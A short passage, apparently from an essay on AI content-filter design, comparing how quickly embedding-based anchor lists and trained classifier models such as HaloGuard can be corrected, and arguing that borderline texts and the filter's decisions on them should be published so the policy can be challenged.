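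An anchor set is also faster to correct than a trained model. Embedding a new anchor takes a fraction of a second, and rerunning the tests may take minutes. Training the two HaloGuard models took 8 and 31 hours on two high-end processors, not counting the time to produce new data. When a harmless word is suddenly in the news, a quick correction may matter more than a better average score.

Nobody can tell from a listed word like "accelerant" how far its cone extends or which innocent questions fall inside, so the published material should also include borderline texts and the filter's decision on each. An operator can also write the definitions by hand and train a classifier on examples of them. People can then still challenge the policy, but a successful objection takes effect only after the next training run, unless the operator keeps a small list of hand-made exceptions in the meantime.
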